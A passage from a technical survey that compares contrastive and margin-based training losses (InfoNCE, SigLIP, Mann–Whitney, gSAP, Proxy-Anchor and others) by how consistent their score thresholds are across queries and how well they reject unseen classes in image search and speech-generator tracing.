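The two losses with relative margins ranked images slightly better than InfoNCE but were slightly worse at separating right from wrong pairs across queries. Cross-Example Softmax improved the separation by more than a third and recall at 1 by about one point. The area is still small at 20.1%, partly because each caption has one right image and 12,558 wrong ones, some of which may fit the caption just as well.

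The new model's absolute scores were also more informative. When no image scored above 0.6 for a caption, the caption was often vague or described little that a picture could show. Images that scored above 0.6 mostly fitted their captions, with exceptions such as a query about a hot air balloon and a winery that returned balloons without wineries.

Veit and Wilber also tested the models on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs not used in training. Recall at 1 rose from 29.2% to 29.9%, and to 30.5% with negative mining. They report only recall for it, so the test does not show whether a common threshold would also work on these photographs.

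### Bounding the area above the curve

The Mann–Whitney loss of Sheikholeslami and colleagues also compares right and wrong pairs across queries, but it compares them two at a time. For a right pair with score *s*<sup>+</sup> and a wrong pair with score *s*<sup>−</sup>, which may belong to different queries, the loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)/\tau}\right)$$

This loss is binary cross-entropy on the difference between the scores, where the correct answer is always that the right pair scores higher. The name comes from a statistical test that counts how often members of one group exceed members of another. Dividing that count by the number of comparisons gives the AUC.

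A short argument connects the loss to the AUC. Whenever a wrong pair outscores a right one, the difference is negative and the loss is above log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the loss by log 2 therefore gives at least 1 for every such error, and never less than 0 for a correct comparison. The average of the divided loss must then be at least the proportion of errors, which is the area above the ROC curve:

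$$1 - \text{AUC} \le \frac{\text{average loss}}{\log 2}$$

An average loss of 0.07, for instance, guarantees an AUC of about 0.9 on the same data, though not on other collections. An InfoNCE loss close to zero gives no such guarantee. However, AUC treats all wrong pairs alike. In Cross-Example Softmax, the highest-scoring wrong pairs dominate the sum, which may suit systems that can tolerate only a few false matches.

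To test performance on unfamiliar text, Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained three language models of different sizes on sentence pairs from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then searched 14 collections outside the training data, on subjects such as finance, climate and Covid-19. For the AUC, they compared relevant passages with the 500 highest-scoring irrelevant passages for each query. They measured ranking by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which scores a query 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top, 0.5 if it is second, and so on.

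| Model | AUC, InfoNCE | AUC, Mann–Whitney | MRR, InfoNCE | MRR, Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Base | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Large | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Both separation and ranking improved on average, though not on every collection. But even with an AUC of 0.65, 35% of the difficult wrong passages, or 175 per query, outscore an average right passage, so no single threshold would work well.

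In a further comparison, using MiniLM with several batch sizes and numbers of difficult negatives, the Mann–Whitney loss gave better separation than InfoNCE but slightly worse ranking. Its AUC was 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 for InfoNCE, and its recall at 1 was 0.34 to 0.35, compared with 0.36 to 0.38. The Mann–Whitney loss also needed more training steps to reach its best result in all 12 combinations of model size and training set. Sheikholeslami and colleagues suspect that a score with one meaning for all queries is harder to learn.

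### A common scale without a zero

Cross-Example Softmax and the Mann–Whitney loss both encourage scores from different queries to share a scale, but neither determines the threshold for a match on that scale. Both losses depend only on differences between scores, so adding 0.2 to every score of every query leaves them unchanged, although adding 0.2 to query 2's scores alone would change them. After 0.2 is added to every score, the right threshold for the repaired example would be 0.95 instead of 0.75.

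This remaining freedom is much less troublesome than a separate offset for each query, because a developer can find one threshold from a sample of queries with known answers and use it for the rest, at least if new queries resemble the sample. With separate offsets, there may be no single threshold that works well for all queries.

### A learned bias for every pair

SigLIP, a method for training image–text models at Google DeepMind, also supplies a zero point. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, ask of every image and caption in a batch whether they belong together. This is binary cross-entropy over classes, with captions in place of classes. The logit of a pair with cosine *c* is

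$$z = t\,c + b$$

where the multiplier *t* and the bias *b* are the same for all pairs, and training adjusts both. A logit of zero, at a cosine of −*b*/*t*, is the point where the model considers a match as likely as not.

This loss also stays the same if you add a constant to every cosine and lower the bias to compensate. But because the bias offsets the shift, a logit of zero means the same thing wherever the cosines lie.

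| Loss | Shift that leaves the loss unchanged | Common scale | Zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, one direction | A different constant for each query | No | No |
| Cross-Example Softmax | One constant for all pairs | Yes | No |
| Mann–Whitney | One constant for all pairs | Yes | No |
| SigLIP | None, for logits that include the bias | Yes | Yes |

Zhai and colleagues introduced the bias to stabilise the start of training, when the wrong pairs would otherwise outweigh the right ones, as in SphereFace2. They start with *t* = 10 and *b* = −10, so a pair with a cosine of zero starts with a probability of about one in 22,000. In a short training run, the model reached 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labelled images, compared with 62.0% with no bias and 61.7% with a bias starting at 0.

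What a logit of zero means depends on the ratio of wrong to right pairs in training. When Zhai and colleagues randomly removed wrong pairs from each batch, cutting the ratio from 16,000 wrong pairs per right one to 1.6, the bias and the logits rose. In an ideal model, the logits would rise by the natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 9.2. A logit of zero therefore means even odds in a training batch, not in the collection that a system later searches. Suppose a model trained with about 32,000 wrong captions per image searches a million images for the one that fits a caption. If the wrong pairs are otherwise like those in training, only about one in 30 pairs with a logit of zero is right. The developer has to raise the threshold by about 3.4 to restore even odds.

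*BiXSE* (Tsirigotis, Adlakha and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loss for text search and interprets the bias in the same way. The bias has the same value for every query and document, so it can compensate for the surplus of wrong pairs but cannot help distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. The loss also accepts partial matches, using grades from a language model as targets. Models trained with it ranked documents better than those trained with InfoNCE across several model sizes.

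Learning the bias and the multiplier may also prevent useless solutions. *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* (2024) works out which embeddings minimise the loss when both are fixed. According to Bangachev and colleagues' summary, in most cases either each image's embedding coincides with its caption's, or every image's embedding points in the opposite direction to every caption's, so that all pairs have a cosine of −1 whether they match or not. When the bias and multiplier are learned, the loss can approach zero only if one threshold separates all matching pairs from all non-matching ones. Bangachev and colleagues found that the scores of a released SigLIP model nearly met this condition on ImageNet.

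Users often discard the zero point by applying a softmax to the scores of the candidate classes. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), this is typical when people classify images with SigLIP.

### Testing the losses against each other

Zhai and colleagues compared SigLIP with softmax by accuracy and recall, which depend only on the order of scores. SigLIP did better with small batches, but the gap closed as batches grew. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) adds global average precision to the comparison. Its experiments continue training a released CLIP model on 11 million image–caption pairs with InfoNCE, SigLIP or a new loss called gSAP. For each right pair, gSAP estimates how many right and wrong pairs in the whole batch score higher, using a steep sigmoid in place of each yes-or-no comparison. It therefore optimises an approximation of global average precision. Like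 the Mann–Whitney loss, gSAP doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount.

The table gives global average precision on three collections outside the training data. Figures in brackets are per-query average precision for finding images from captions. All figures are means of three runs with batches of 2,304.

| Loss | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 41.3 (71.9) | 56.1 (75.1) | 18.7 (49.6) |
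| SigLIP | 43.2 (72.5) | 58.5 (76.3) | 19.4 (50.6) |
| gSAP | 45.1 (73.2) | 59.7 (76.6) | 21.4 (51.3) |

SigLIP was better than InfoNCE on both measures, but its advantage across queries was modest and did not hold in every setting. With batches of 3,072, its global average precision on MS COCO was 18.7, compared with 19.9 for InfoNCE. The test may understate SigLIP's performance, because the models had first learned to score with InfoNCE and the bias started at 0, which had worked badly for Zhai and colleagues.

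To separate ranking from consistency across queries, the paper also computes the highest global average precision a model could reach if each query's scores could be rescaled freely without changing their order. The next figures are for searching photographs of plant and animal species that were absent from training.

| Loss | Global average precision | Highest possible with the same rankings | Share reached |
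|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-Anchor | 21.8 | 48.9 | 45% |
| ArcFace | 23.0 | 48.9 | 47% |
| Average precision per query | 27.8 | 54.1 | 51% |
| Contrastive loss on image pairs | 28.0 | 48.2 | 58% |
| gSAP | 31.6 | 53.8 | 59% |

Proxy-Anchor and the contrastive loss both use absolute margins, but the contrastive loss gave much more consistent scores. A likely reason is that it applies its margin to pairs of images, which are what the search compares. Proxy-Anchor applies its margins to images and proxies, and the search does not use proxies. Even gSAP reached only 59% of what its rankings allowed. Adding the regulariser from the threshold-consistency study by Zhang and colleagues made scores more consistent for some of the per-query losses but did not improve gSAP.

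### Queries with no answer

The same paper tested InfoNCE, gSAP and the per-query version of gSAP, but not SigLIP, on searches where many queries have no match. One collection holds photographs of museum exhibits, and many of its queries show something not in the museum. gSAP and its per-query version both had a global average precision of 73.0 without those queries, but when they were included, gSAP scored 62.8 and the per-query version 58.3. gSAP's advantage therefore came entirely from how scores compared across queries. InfoNCE fell from 72.2 to 56.2 when those queries were included.

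Better ranking within each query can also help a system reject unknown inputs. In a test on recognising individual animals, the evaluators set a threshold for each source dataset that accepted 95% of queries showing known animals. At those thresholds, the InfoNCE model rejected 47% of queries showing unknown animals, the per-query version 54% and gSAP 56%. The per-query version, which is trained without comparing scores across queries, thus achieved most of gSAP's improvement over InfoNCE.

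Correcting scores after training sometimes helps more than changing the loss. In a search for edited copies of images, a single threshold with 90% precision found 22% of the copies with InfoNCE and 29% with gSAP. Normalising the scores against a set of background images raised these figures to 55% and 57%. But normalisation made results worse in a search for particular objects among many distracting images. Including unanswerable queries in that search lowered gSAP's global average precision from 22.7 to 8.7, and normalisation lowered it further to 4.3.

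## Comparisons of losses on unseen classes

Two studies from 2026 trained classifiers with different losses and tested them on classes that were absent from training. In one, a margin-based proxy loss rejected unseen speech generators much better than cross-entropy did. In the other, which used photographs, cross-entropy was the most consistent of four losses. The results conflict less than they seem to, because only the first study included a decoupled loss. Both studies also changed the scoring rule along with the loss, so it is hard to tell which of the two made the difference. (A scoring rule is the formula that turns an input's scores into a single measure of familiarity.)

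### Proxy-Anchor on speech generators

Neamtu and colleagues froze Wav2Vec2-BERT, a speech model pretrained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled audio, and averaged its fourth-layer features over time to get 1,024 numbers per recording. They trained only a linear projection of these numbers and one proxy per generator, using the Proxy-Anchor loss with its usual margin of 0.1. As a baseline, they fitted logistic regression, a linear softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy, to the same features.

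The recordings came from 140 text-to-speech systems in 51 languages. In one experiment, each system was its own class, and there were 120 known classes. In the other, versions of the same architecture shared a class, and there were 110. Both experiments held out another 20 classes, ten for setting the threshold and ten for testing.

Proxy-Anchor and logistic regression were almost equally accurate on known generators, at 99.76% and 99.59% with merged classes and 98.23% and 98.16% without merging. They differed more in how well they rejected unknown generators. In the table, "wrongly flagged" is the share of known recordings that the system labeled unknown, at a threshold meant to catch 95% of unknown recordings.

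| Classes | Loss | Scoring rule | AUROC | Wrongly flagged | Unknown caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, merged | Cross-entropy | Entropy | 97.13% | 16.51% | Not known |
| 110, merged | Proxy-Anchor | Entropy | 99.08% | 3.53% | 94% |
| 110, merged | Proxy-Anchor | Softmax energy | 99.14% | 3.15% | 94% |
| 110, merged | Proxy-Anchor | Proxy distance | 99.35% | 2.04% | 91% |
| 120, unmerged | Cross-entropy | Entropy | 97.02% | 13.73% | Not known |
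| 120, unmerged | Proxy-Anchor | Entropy | 97.98% | 9.59% | 94% |
| 120, unmerged | Proxy-Anchor | Softmax energy | 98.32% | 10.74% | 96% |
| 120, unmerged | Proxy-Anchor | Proxy distance | 98.54% | 11.29% | 97% |

For merged classes, the headline rates are 2.04% for Proxy-Anchor and 16.51% for logistic regression, but the first uses proxy distance and the second uses entropy. The paper tried three scoring rules for Proxy-Anchor and picked the one with the lowest rate in each experiment, but used only entropy for logistic regression. When both use entropy, the rates are 3.53% and 16.51%, so most of the gap remains. Without merging, the entropy rates are 9.59% and 13.73%, a much smaller gap.

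The last column of the table is not in the paper but follows from two other figures that it reports for Proxy-Anchor. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged recordings that really are unknown, and *F*<sub>1</sub> combines precision with the share of unknown recordings caught, *R*. Solving for *R* gives

$$R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1}$$

For proxy distance with merged classes, precision (*P*) is 0.972 and *F*<sub>1</sub> is 0.941, so recall (*R*) is about 0.91. The system therefore caught about 91% of the unknown test recordings, not 95%, while wrongly flagging 2.04% of the known ones. The threshold came from ten other unknown generators and did not give exactly the same detection rate on the test recordings.

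This also casts doubt on the ranking of the scoring rules. Entropy had the lowest rate of false flags without merging, and proxy distance had the lowest with merging, but each also detected the fewest unknown recordings in that setting. Proxy distance had the highest AUROC, which needs no threshold, in both settings.

Of the three rules, only proxy distance (one minus the highest cosine) depends on the overall level of the scores. Entropy doesn't, and neither does softmax energy, because it takes the log-sum-exp of the softmax shares rather than of the cosines themselves. Proxy-Anchor still beat the baseline with both entropy and softmax energy, so its advantage can't come only from a more meaningful score level. Training must also have changed the differences between a recording's scores.

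The comparison also does not isolate the effect of decoupling, because logistic regression uses ordinary logits, while the Proxy-Anchor system has an extra projection and normalises its embeddings to length one. A fairer control would train the same projection and proxies with softmax cross-entropy on scaled cosines. The paper also compares its system with an earlier one on an older version of the dataset, where the false-flag rates were 3.36% and 8.30%, respectively. This compares two complete systems, so the loss may explain little of the difference.

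The choice of generators also matters, because one difficult generator can largely determine the threshold. If ten generators contribute equally many recordings, a threshold that catches 95% of the recordings can miss half of those from one generator and none from the others. With a generator like Veena, which Negroni and colleagues could hardly ever reject, the system would have to flag many more known recordings or miss the 95% target.

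Negroni and colleagues also compared two versions of their network trained with the same loss, one with three stored patterns per generator family and the other with six. The version with six was slightly more accurate on known families (99.65% against 99.27%), but its average AUROC for unknown families was lower (83.8% against 89.8%). This 6-point drop in AUROC is larger than any difference between Proxy-Anchor and logistic regression in the table. They suggest that extra patterns give an unseen generator more chances to match one of them closely.

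### Four losses on photographs

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares four losses for training the same ResNet-18 network: cross-entropy, a prototype loss, the triplet loss from metric learning, and a loss based on average precision. It tests the trained networks on OpenOOD, with five runs for each combination of loss and dataset. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

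| Loss | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 / 90.98 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 87.87 / 91.28 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Average precision | 88.80 / 92.34 | 79.32 / 77.68 | 82.47 / 90.54 |
| Triplet | 88.85 / 92.25 | 76.95 / 80.50 | 74.44 / 84.70 |

Cross-entropy had the best near-OOD results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and the best far-OOD result on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-10, the triplet and average-precision losses did slightly better. Some gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, for example, the triplet loss beat cross-entropy on far-OOD images by 0.04 points, while the standard deviations across runs were 1.05 and 0.75. But on ImageNet-200, the prototype loss trailed cross-entropy by 2.8 points on near-OOD images, and both standard deviations were below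 0.2.

The triplet network was also a much worse classifier, with an accuracy of 69.0% on CIFAR-100 and 68.1% on ImageNet-200, compared with 77.1% and 86.7% for cross-entropy. Accurate networks tend to detect unseen classes better, so its weak detection results may reflect its low accuracy more than triplet training itself. The other three losses gave accuracies within about one percentage point of each other on every dataset.

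The prototype loss sounds like the natural counterpart of Proxy-Anchor, but it is mostly softmax cross-entropy in another form. It replaces each logit with minus *τ* times the squared distance between the embedding *f* and a learned prototype *m*<sub>*k*</sub>. Multiplying out the square gives

$$-\tau \lVert f - m_k \rVert^2 = -\tau \lVert f \rVert^2 + 2\tau\, f \cdot m_k - \tau \lVert m_k \rVert^2$$

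The first term on the right is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. This leaves an ordinary linear classifier with class vectors 2*τm*<sub>*k*</sub> and biases −*τ*‖*m*<sub>*k*</sub>‖². This part of the loss is therefore shift invariant.

A second part, the centre term, does set a level for the right class. It penalises the squared distance to the correct prototype, with a weight *λ* of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on the other datasets. If training averages both parts over the batch, the total pull on that distance is

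$$\tau(1 - p_y) + \lambda$$

With *τ* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.001, the centre term provides most of the pull toward the correct prototype once the model gives the right class a probability above 99%, so it can matter late in training despite its small weight. But it doesn't set a level for the distances to wrong prototypes, so the loss as a whole is not decoupled in the way Proxy-Anchor is.

The detector then discards any information about absolute distance that the centre term has created. Genç and colleagues scored the prototype network by entropy on CIFAR-10 and by maximum softmax probability on the other two datasets. Suppose one image has squared distances of 5, 55 and 65 to three prototypes, and another has 505, 555 and 565. With *τ* = 0.1, the top class gets a probability of 0.991 in both cases. Both rules therefore score the two images as equally familiar, even though the second is far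 from every prototype.

For each class, the average precision loss sorts the images in a batch by their score for that class and rewards the network for putting the class's own images at the top. It is the only one of the four losses that clearly constrains how an image's class scores compare with those of other images, much as the losses for search systems compare scores across queries. However, Genç and colleagues scored the network trained with this loss by entropy, as they did the others.

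The study supports cross-entropy as a sensible default with common scoring rules. It does not test whether a decoupled loss makes a threshold on the scores more useful, because none of its losses sets separate targets for positive and negative scores. Genç and colleagues note that their results describe pairings of a loss with a scoring rule, not the effect of the loss alone. They used only AUROC, so the study has no error rates at a threshold to compare with those for speech generators.

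### Binary and softmax cross-entropy

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a closer test of decoupling in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*. They trained networks on cosines multiplied by 32, using either softmax or binary cross-entropy without a margin, and tested them on unseen classes. Three of the four tests split the ten classes of a small-image dataset into known and unknown classes. The fourth, CIFAR+50, took its known classes from CIFAR-10 and 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five trials, with learned biases that started at zero and with no biases.

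| Test | Softmax, with biases | Binary, with biases | Softmax, no biases | Binary, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.63% | 99.29% | 96.74% | 90.22% |
| SVHN | 94.42% | 95.21% | 94.44% | 66.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.86% | 85.70% | 74.34% | 68.14% |
| CIFAR+50 | 87.82% | 90.06% | 78.34% | 62.17% |

With learned biases, binary cross-entropy gave the best results on all four tests, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. It also gave the best results on all four when the biases started at 5 or 10. The gains are modest but consistent, and they come from changing little besides the loss.

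Li and colleagues also report the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which counts a known image only if the system both accepts it and classifies it correctly. On CIFAR-10, OSCR was 2.3 points below AUROC for softmax and 2.2 points below it for binary cross-entropy. Misclassified images therefore lowered the scores of both losses by about the same amount, so the difference between the losses comes from how well they separated known images from unknown ones, not from how well they classified the known images.

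One possible reason is that binary cross-entropy makes classes compact sooner. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a digit classifier until every cosine was within 0.0035 of its ideal value, which is 1 for the right class and −1/9 for the others. With a multiplier of 9, softmax took 1,448 passes through the data and binary cross-entropy took 53. The softmax gradients fade early, which would explain the difference.

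Without biases, the binary loss did far worse than softmax. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned threshold is essential. They may be right, but something besides the missing threshold may have gone wrong in these runs. On SVHN, the binary loss without biases had an OSCR of 71.0% and an AUROC of 66.6%. If both measures use the same familiarity score, OSCR cannot exceed AUROC, because AUROC counts every accepted image from the known classes and OSCR counts only those that are also classified correctly. OSCR also exceeds AUROC on CIFAR+50. Softmax lost more than nine points on both CIFAR tests without biases, although a bias shared by all classes has no effect on it.

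The tests are also small, with at most ten known classes, so their results may not hold on larger benchmarks. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) found that results reversed on a larger benchmark for some methods that train on outliers. On versions of CIFAR-10 with four known classes, all three such methods beat ordinary cross-entropy, by up to 5.9 points of OSCR. On ImageNet, outlier exposure and Objectosphere scored below cross-entropy when the outliers resembled known classes.

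This happened because both methods shorten the embeddings of outliers, and known classes that resembled the outliers got short embeddings too. Van den Bergh and colleagues reproduced this with handwritten digits, using outliers that were easy to confuse with 1 and 9. Depending on the scoring rule and the method, the system accepted and correctly classified between 58% and 89% of the 1s, but more than 96% of most other digits. Adding an extra class for outliers avoided the problem. Binary cross-entropy without outliers does not necessarily fail in the same way, but its results on six classes are not enough to predict its results on a thousand.

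### Comparing recordings directly

Verification systems compare recordings directly, so tests of them can use the same scoring rule for every loss, the cosine between two embeddings. This makes the losses easier to compare. In the face and speaker tests described earlier, SphereFace2 often did better than softmax losses with margins under this rule. Losses borrowed from biometrics have done less well in tests on speech generators.

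*The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing* (Firc, Lička and colleagues, 2026) compares softmax cross-entropy over 24 training generators with a binary loss on pairs of recordings. The binary loss trains the model to predict whether both recordings come from the same generator and, like SigLIP, has a learned multiplier and bias. The equal error rate was 8.6% with softmax and 14.9% with the binary loss on random pairs. Choosing harder pairs and also training the underlying speech model lowered the binary loss's error rate to 12.4%, while training the speech model lowered the softmax error rate to 8.0%. Pairwise losses with a margin on the cosine did worse than the binary ones.

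The binary loss separated the average scores of matching and non-matching pairs more widely than softmax did, but it also spread the scores out, so more non-matching pairs scored very high. At a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 non-matching pairs, softmax accepted 19% of matching pairs, while the binary loss with random pairs accepted 9%.

A small number of dimensions is not enough to explain the binary loss's result, although Firc and colleagues first suspected it was. About 13 directions accounted for 99% of the variation in the binary loss's embeddings, compared with 121 for softmax, but when they restricted the softmax embeddings to ten dimensions, the error rate was 7.1%. On a second dataset, all the systems had error rates near 30%, and the differences between losses were small relative to the variation between runs.

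This is evidence against one decoupled loss, but not against proxy losses. The pairwise system had no class vectors and was trained on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. Softmax compared every recording with all 24 classes at once, as Proxy-Anchor would. Firc and colleagues mention proxy losses as an alternative that might behave differently.

Koutsianos, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Speech Source Tracing using Metric Learning*, tested relative margins in a similar setting. They trained on 24 generators and tested on 64. Slightly more than half of the test recordings came from generators absent from training. They compared random training batches with batches containing equal numbers of recordings per generator. The table gives the range of equal error rates for a small ResNet across four embedding sizes.

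| Loss | Random batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8.8–49.8% | 8.4–9.6% |
| AM-softmax (the CosFace loss) | 11.8–14.0% | 13.8–16.6% |
| AAM-softmax (the ArcFace loss) | 4.6–5.7% | 8.6–12.0% |
| GE2E | Not tested | 4.9–5.4% |

Neither margin improved on plain softmax when batches were balanced. With random batches, the angular margin gave the best result of all, while plain softmax performed close to chance at three of the four embedding sizes. How batches were filled mattered as much as the loss, but batch size may have contributed to this effect, since random batches held 128 recordings and balanced ones held 12.

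GE2E, a loss from speaker recognition, compares each recording with the average embedding of every generator in the batch. Like binary cross-entropy, it has a learned bias, but the bias cancels because it is added to every score inside a softmax. GE2E's good results therefore do not come from an absolute threshold. Koutsianos and colleagues did not test a decoupled loss.

### Separating the loss from the scoring rule

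Research on chatbots, which must recognise requests outside their known list, has a similar problem separating the effect of the loss from that of the scoring rule. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) includes two relevant earlier methods among its baselines. DOC replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each kind of request and also rejects inputs class by class. DeepUnk trains with a margin loss and then looks for inputs in sparsely populated parts of the embedding space. If either beats a softmax classifier scored by its highest probability, the improvement could come from the loss, the scoring rule or the combination.

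Van den Bergh and colleagues offer a way to divide the credit. They train a network with each of several losses, apply every scoring rule to each network, and fill in a grid. Write *A*(loss, rule) for the result of one combination. The gain of a new system over an old one is then

$$\big[A(\text{new}, \text{old}) - A(\text{old}, \text{old})\big] + \big[A(\text{new}, \text{new}) - A(\text{new}, \text{old})\big]$$

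For Neamtu and colleagues' merged classes, changing the loss while keeping entropy as the scoring rule raised the AUROC by 1.95 points. Replacing entropy with proxy distance under the new loss raised it by a further 0.27 points.

The split might be different if the rule were changed first. For example, if logistic regression had an AUROC of 98% when scored by its highest logit, the rule would account for 0.87 points and the loss for 1.35. The paper scored logistic regression only by entropy, so the real figure is missing.

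In van den Bergh and colleagues' grid, the GHOST scoring rule added about 1.5 points for networks trained only on known classes, whether they were trained with cross-entropy or with ARPL, an open-set method that also uses a softmax. Loss and scoring rule should interact when the loss is decoupled, but the grid includes no such loss. If separate targets give the score level a common meaning, a rule that keeps the level should gain more from them than one that discards it.

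A suitable experiment would use one network, one set of proxies and cosine scores throughout, and vary two features of the loss independently.

| | No margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Scores compared with each other | Softmax on scaled cosines | CosFace |
| Scores in separate terms | Binary cross-entropy with a learned bias | SphereFace2 |

Adding Proxy-Anchor as a fifth loss could show whether its weighting of hard examples helps. Each trained network would be scored in at least three ways: by the highest cosine, which keeps the overall score level; by the gap between the two highest cosines, which removes it; and by the distance to the nearest training embeddings, which doesn't use the proxies. If decoupling improved all three about equally, better embeddings would be the likely reason. If it mainly improved the highest cosine, the reason would be a more consistent score level.

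A further check, which needs no additional training, is to subtract each input's average cosine from all of its cosines and apply the highest-score rule again. If rejection gets worse, the average carried useful information. If nothing changes, the network was probably using only differences between scores, regardless of what its loss allowed.

The experimenters should tune the multiplier separately for each loss, since one value can favour softmax and another binary cross-entropy. They should set one threshold using only known inputs and another using some unknown classes as well, then test both thresholds on other unknown classes. Reporting results for each unseen class would reveal cases like Veena that an average can hide. They should also repeat the experiment with different random seeds and different sets of held-out classes, because ten generators are too few to represent all future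 ones.

Most of this work would take little compute with frozen speech features, because each run would train only a linear layer and the proxies. The missing result for logistic regression would take even less, since it only requires applying a different scoring rule to an existing model.

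## What a larger margin does to rejection and to ranking accuracy

A larger margin requires higher positive scores and lower negative ones, which should make inputs from unseen classes easier to reject. If the margin is too large, though, the network may get worse at telling the known classes apart. Published results differ on when this happens, partly because some experiments measure accuracy on the training classes and others on new ones.

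### How a margin can cost accuracy

A recording is ranked correctly as soon as its score for the right class exceeds all the others, but a loss with an absolute margin keeps pushing the scores until they reach their targets. Suppose a recording has a positive score of 0.3 and negative scores of −0.5. Under Proxy-Anchor with the usual margin of 0.1, the gradient on the positive score has a size of 0.05 if the batch holds no other recording of that class. With a margin of 0.4, it is 30.7, close to the maximum of 32, even though the recording was already ranked correctly. This gradient then competes in the weight updates with those from recordings that the network still ranks wrongly.

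*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) weakens the pull on inputs that already stand well clear of other classes. It does this with label smoothing, which sets the target share of the right class slightly below one and spreads the rest over all classes. It smooths an input more when its own class stands out clearly from the strongest competitor, whereas the usual method smooths every input equally. Adding this to four existing losses generally improved AUROC, accuracy on known classes and a measure that combines the two, by up to 4.7%. The study did not vary a margin, but its results suggest that pulling hard on easy inputs can hurt both rejection and accuracy.

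Some inputs can never reach their targets. Suppose a batch holds two recordings labelled A. One is mislabelled and has a cosine of −0.2 to A's proxy, and the other is genuine but difficult and has a cosine of 0.05. Proxy-Anchor with a margin of 0.1 pulls the mislabelled recording with a strength of nearly 32 and the genuine one with 0.01. Without the mislabelled recording, the genuine one would be pulled with a strength of 26.6. A larger margin leaves more inputs unable to reach their targets, and with many classes the geometry alone can make targets unreachable. *ExpFace* (Zheng, 2025) reports that noisy face photographs tend to drift away from the region where clean ones cluster, and proposes a margin that is smaller outside that region.

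A single margin also requires the same separation between every pair of classes, so two versions of the same speech generator have to end up as far apart as two unrelated generators. To separate the two versions, a network may magnify small differences that distinguish their training recordings by chance and do not appear in new ones.

### A larger margin that swaps two generators

In this invented example, generators A and B sound alike and C sounds different. Training can leave the network in either of two states, P or Q. The table lists each known recording's scores for A, B and C, and each unseen recording's highest score.

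| Recording | State P | State Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from A | 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 |
| 2, from B | 0.45, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.10 |
| 3, from C | 0.30, 0.30, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.75 |
| 4, unseen generator | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 5, unseen generator | 0.46 | 0.28 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the network accepts both unseen recordings in state P and rejects both in state Q. But in state Q it mistakes recording 2 for the work of A.

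Take a simple decoupled loss with a fixed point of 0.4 and a margin *m*. It adds up how far each score falls short of its target:

$$L = \max(0,\ 0.4 + m - s_y) + \sum_{k \neq y} \max(0,\ s_k - 0.4 + m)$$

| Recording | P, *m* = 0.05 | Q, *m* = 0.05 | P, *m* = 0.2 | Q, *m* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.70 |

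The loss is lower in P with the small margin and lower in Q with the large one. With the large margin, recording 2 has the same loss in both states, although the network classifies it correctly only in P. Q's lower loss comes entirely from recordings 1 and 3, which the network already classified correctly in P. The loss does not include the unseen recordings, so their lower scores in Q are an assumption about how the network generalises.

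### Measuring how thresholds differ between classes

The Threshold-Consistent Margin study by Zhang and colleagues, the source of the earlier example of coats and T-shirts, examined a related trade-off in image search. For class *i* and a threshold *d* on the distance between two photographs, let *φ* be the share of non-matching pairs that the system rejects and *ψ* the share of matching pairs that it accepts. The study combines them into a utility:

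$$U_i(d) = \frac{2\,\varphi_i(d)\,\psi_i(d)}{\varphi_i(d) + \psi_i(d)}$$

The operating-point-inconsistency score, OPIS, is the average squared difference between a class's utility and the mean utility of all *T* classes:

$$\text{OPIS} = \frac{1}{T\,(d_{\max} - d_{\min})} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \int_{d_{\min}}^{d_{\max}} \big(U_i(d) - \bar{U}(d)\big)^2\, dd$$

The range covers the thresholds at which the system wrongly accepts between 1% and 10% of all non-matching pairs. Suppose the system accepts 90% of matching coats and rejects 90% of non-matching ones, but accepts 98% of matching T-shirts and rejects only 60% of non-matching ones. The utility is then 0.90 for coats and 0.74 for T-shirts. If both values held across the whole range, OPIS would be about 0.006.

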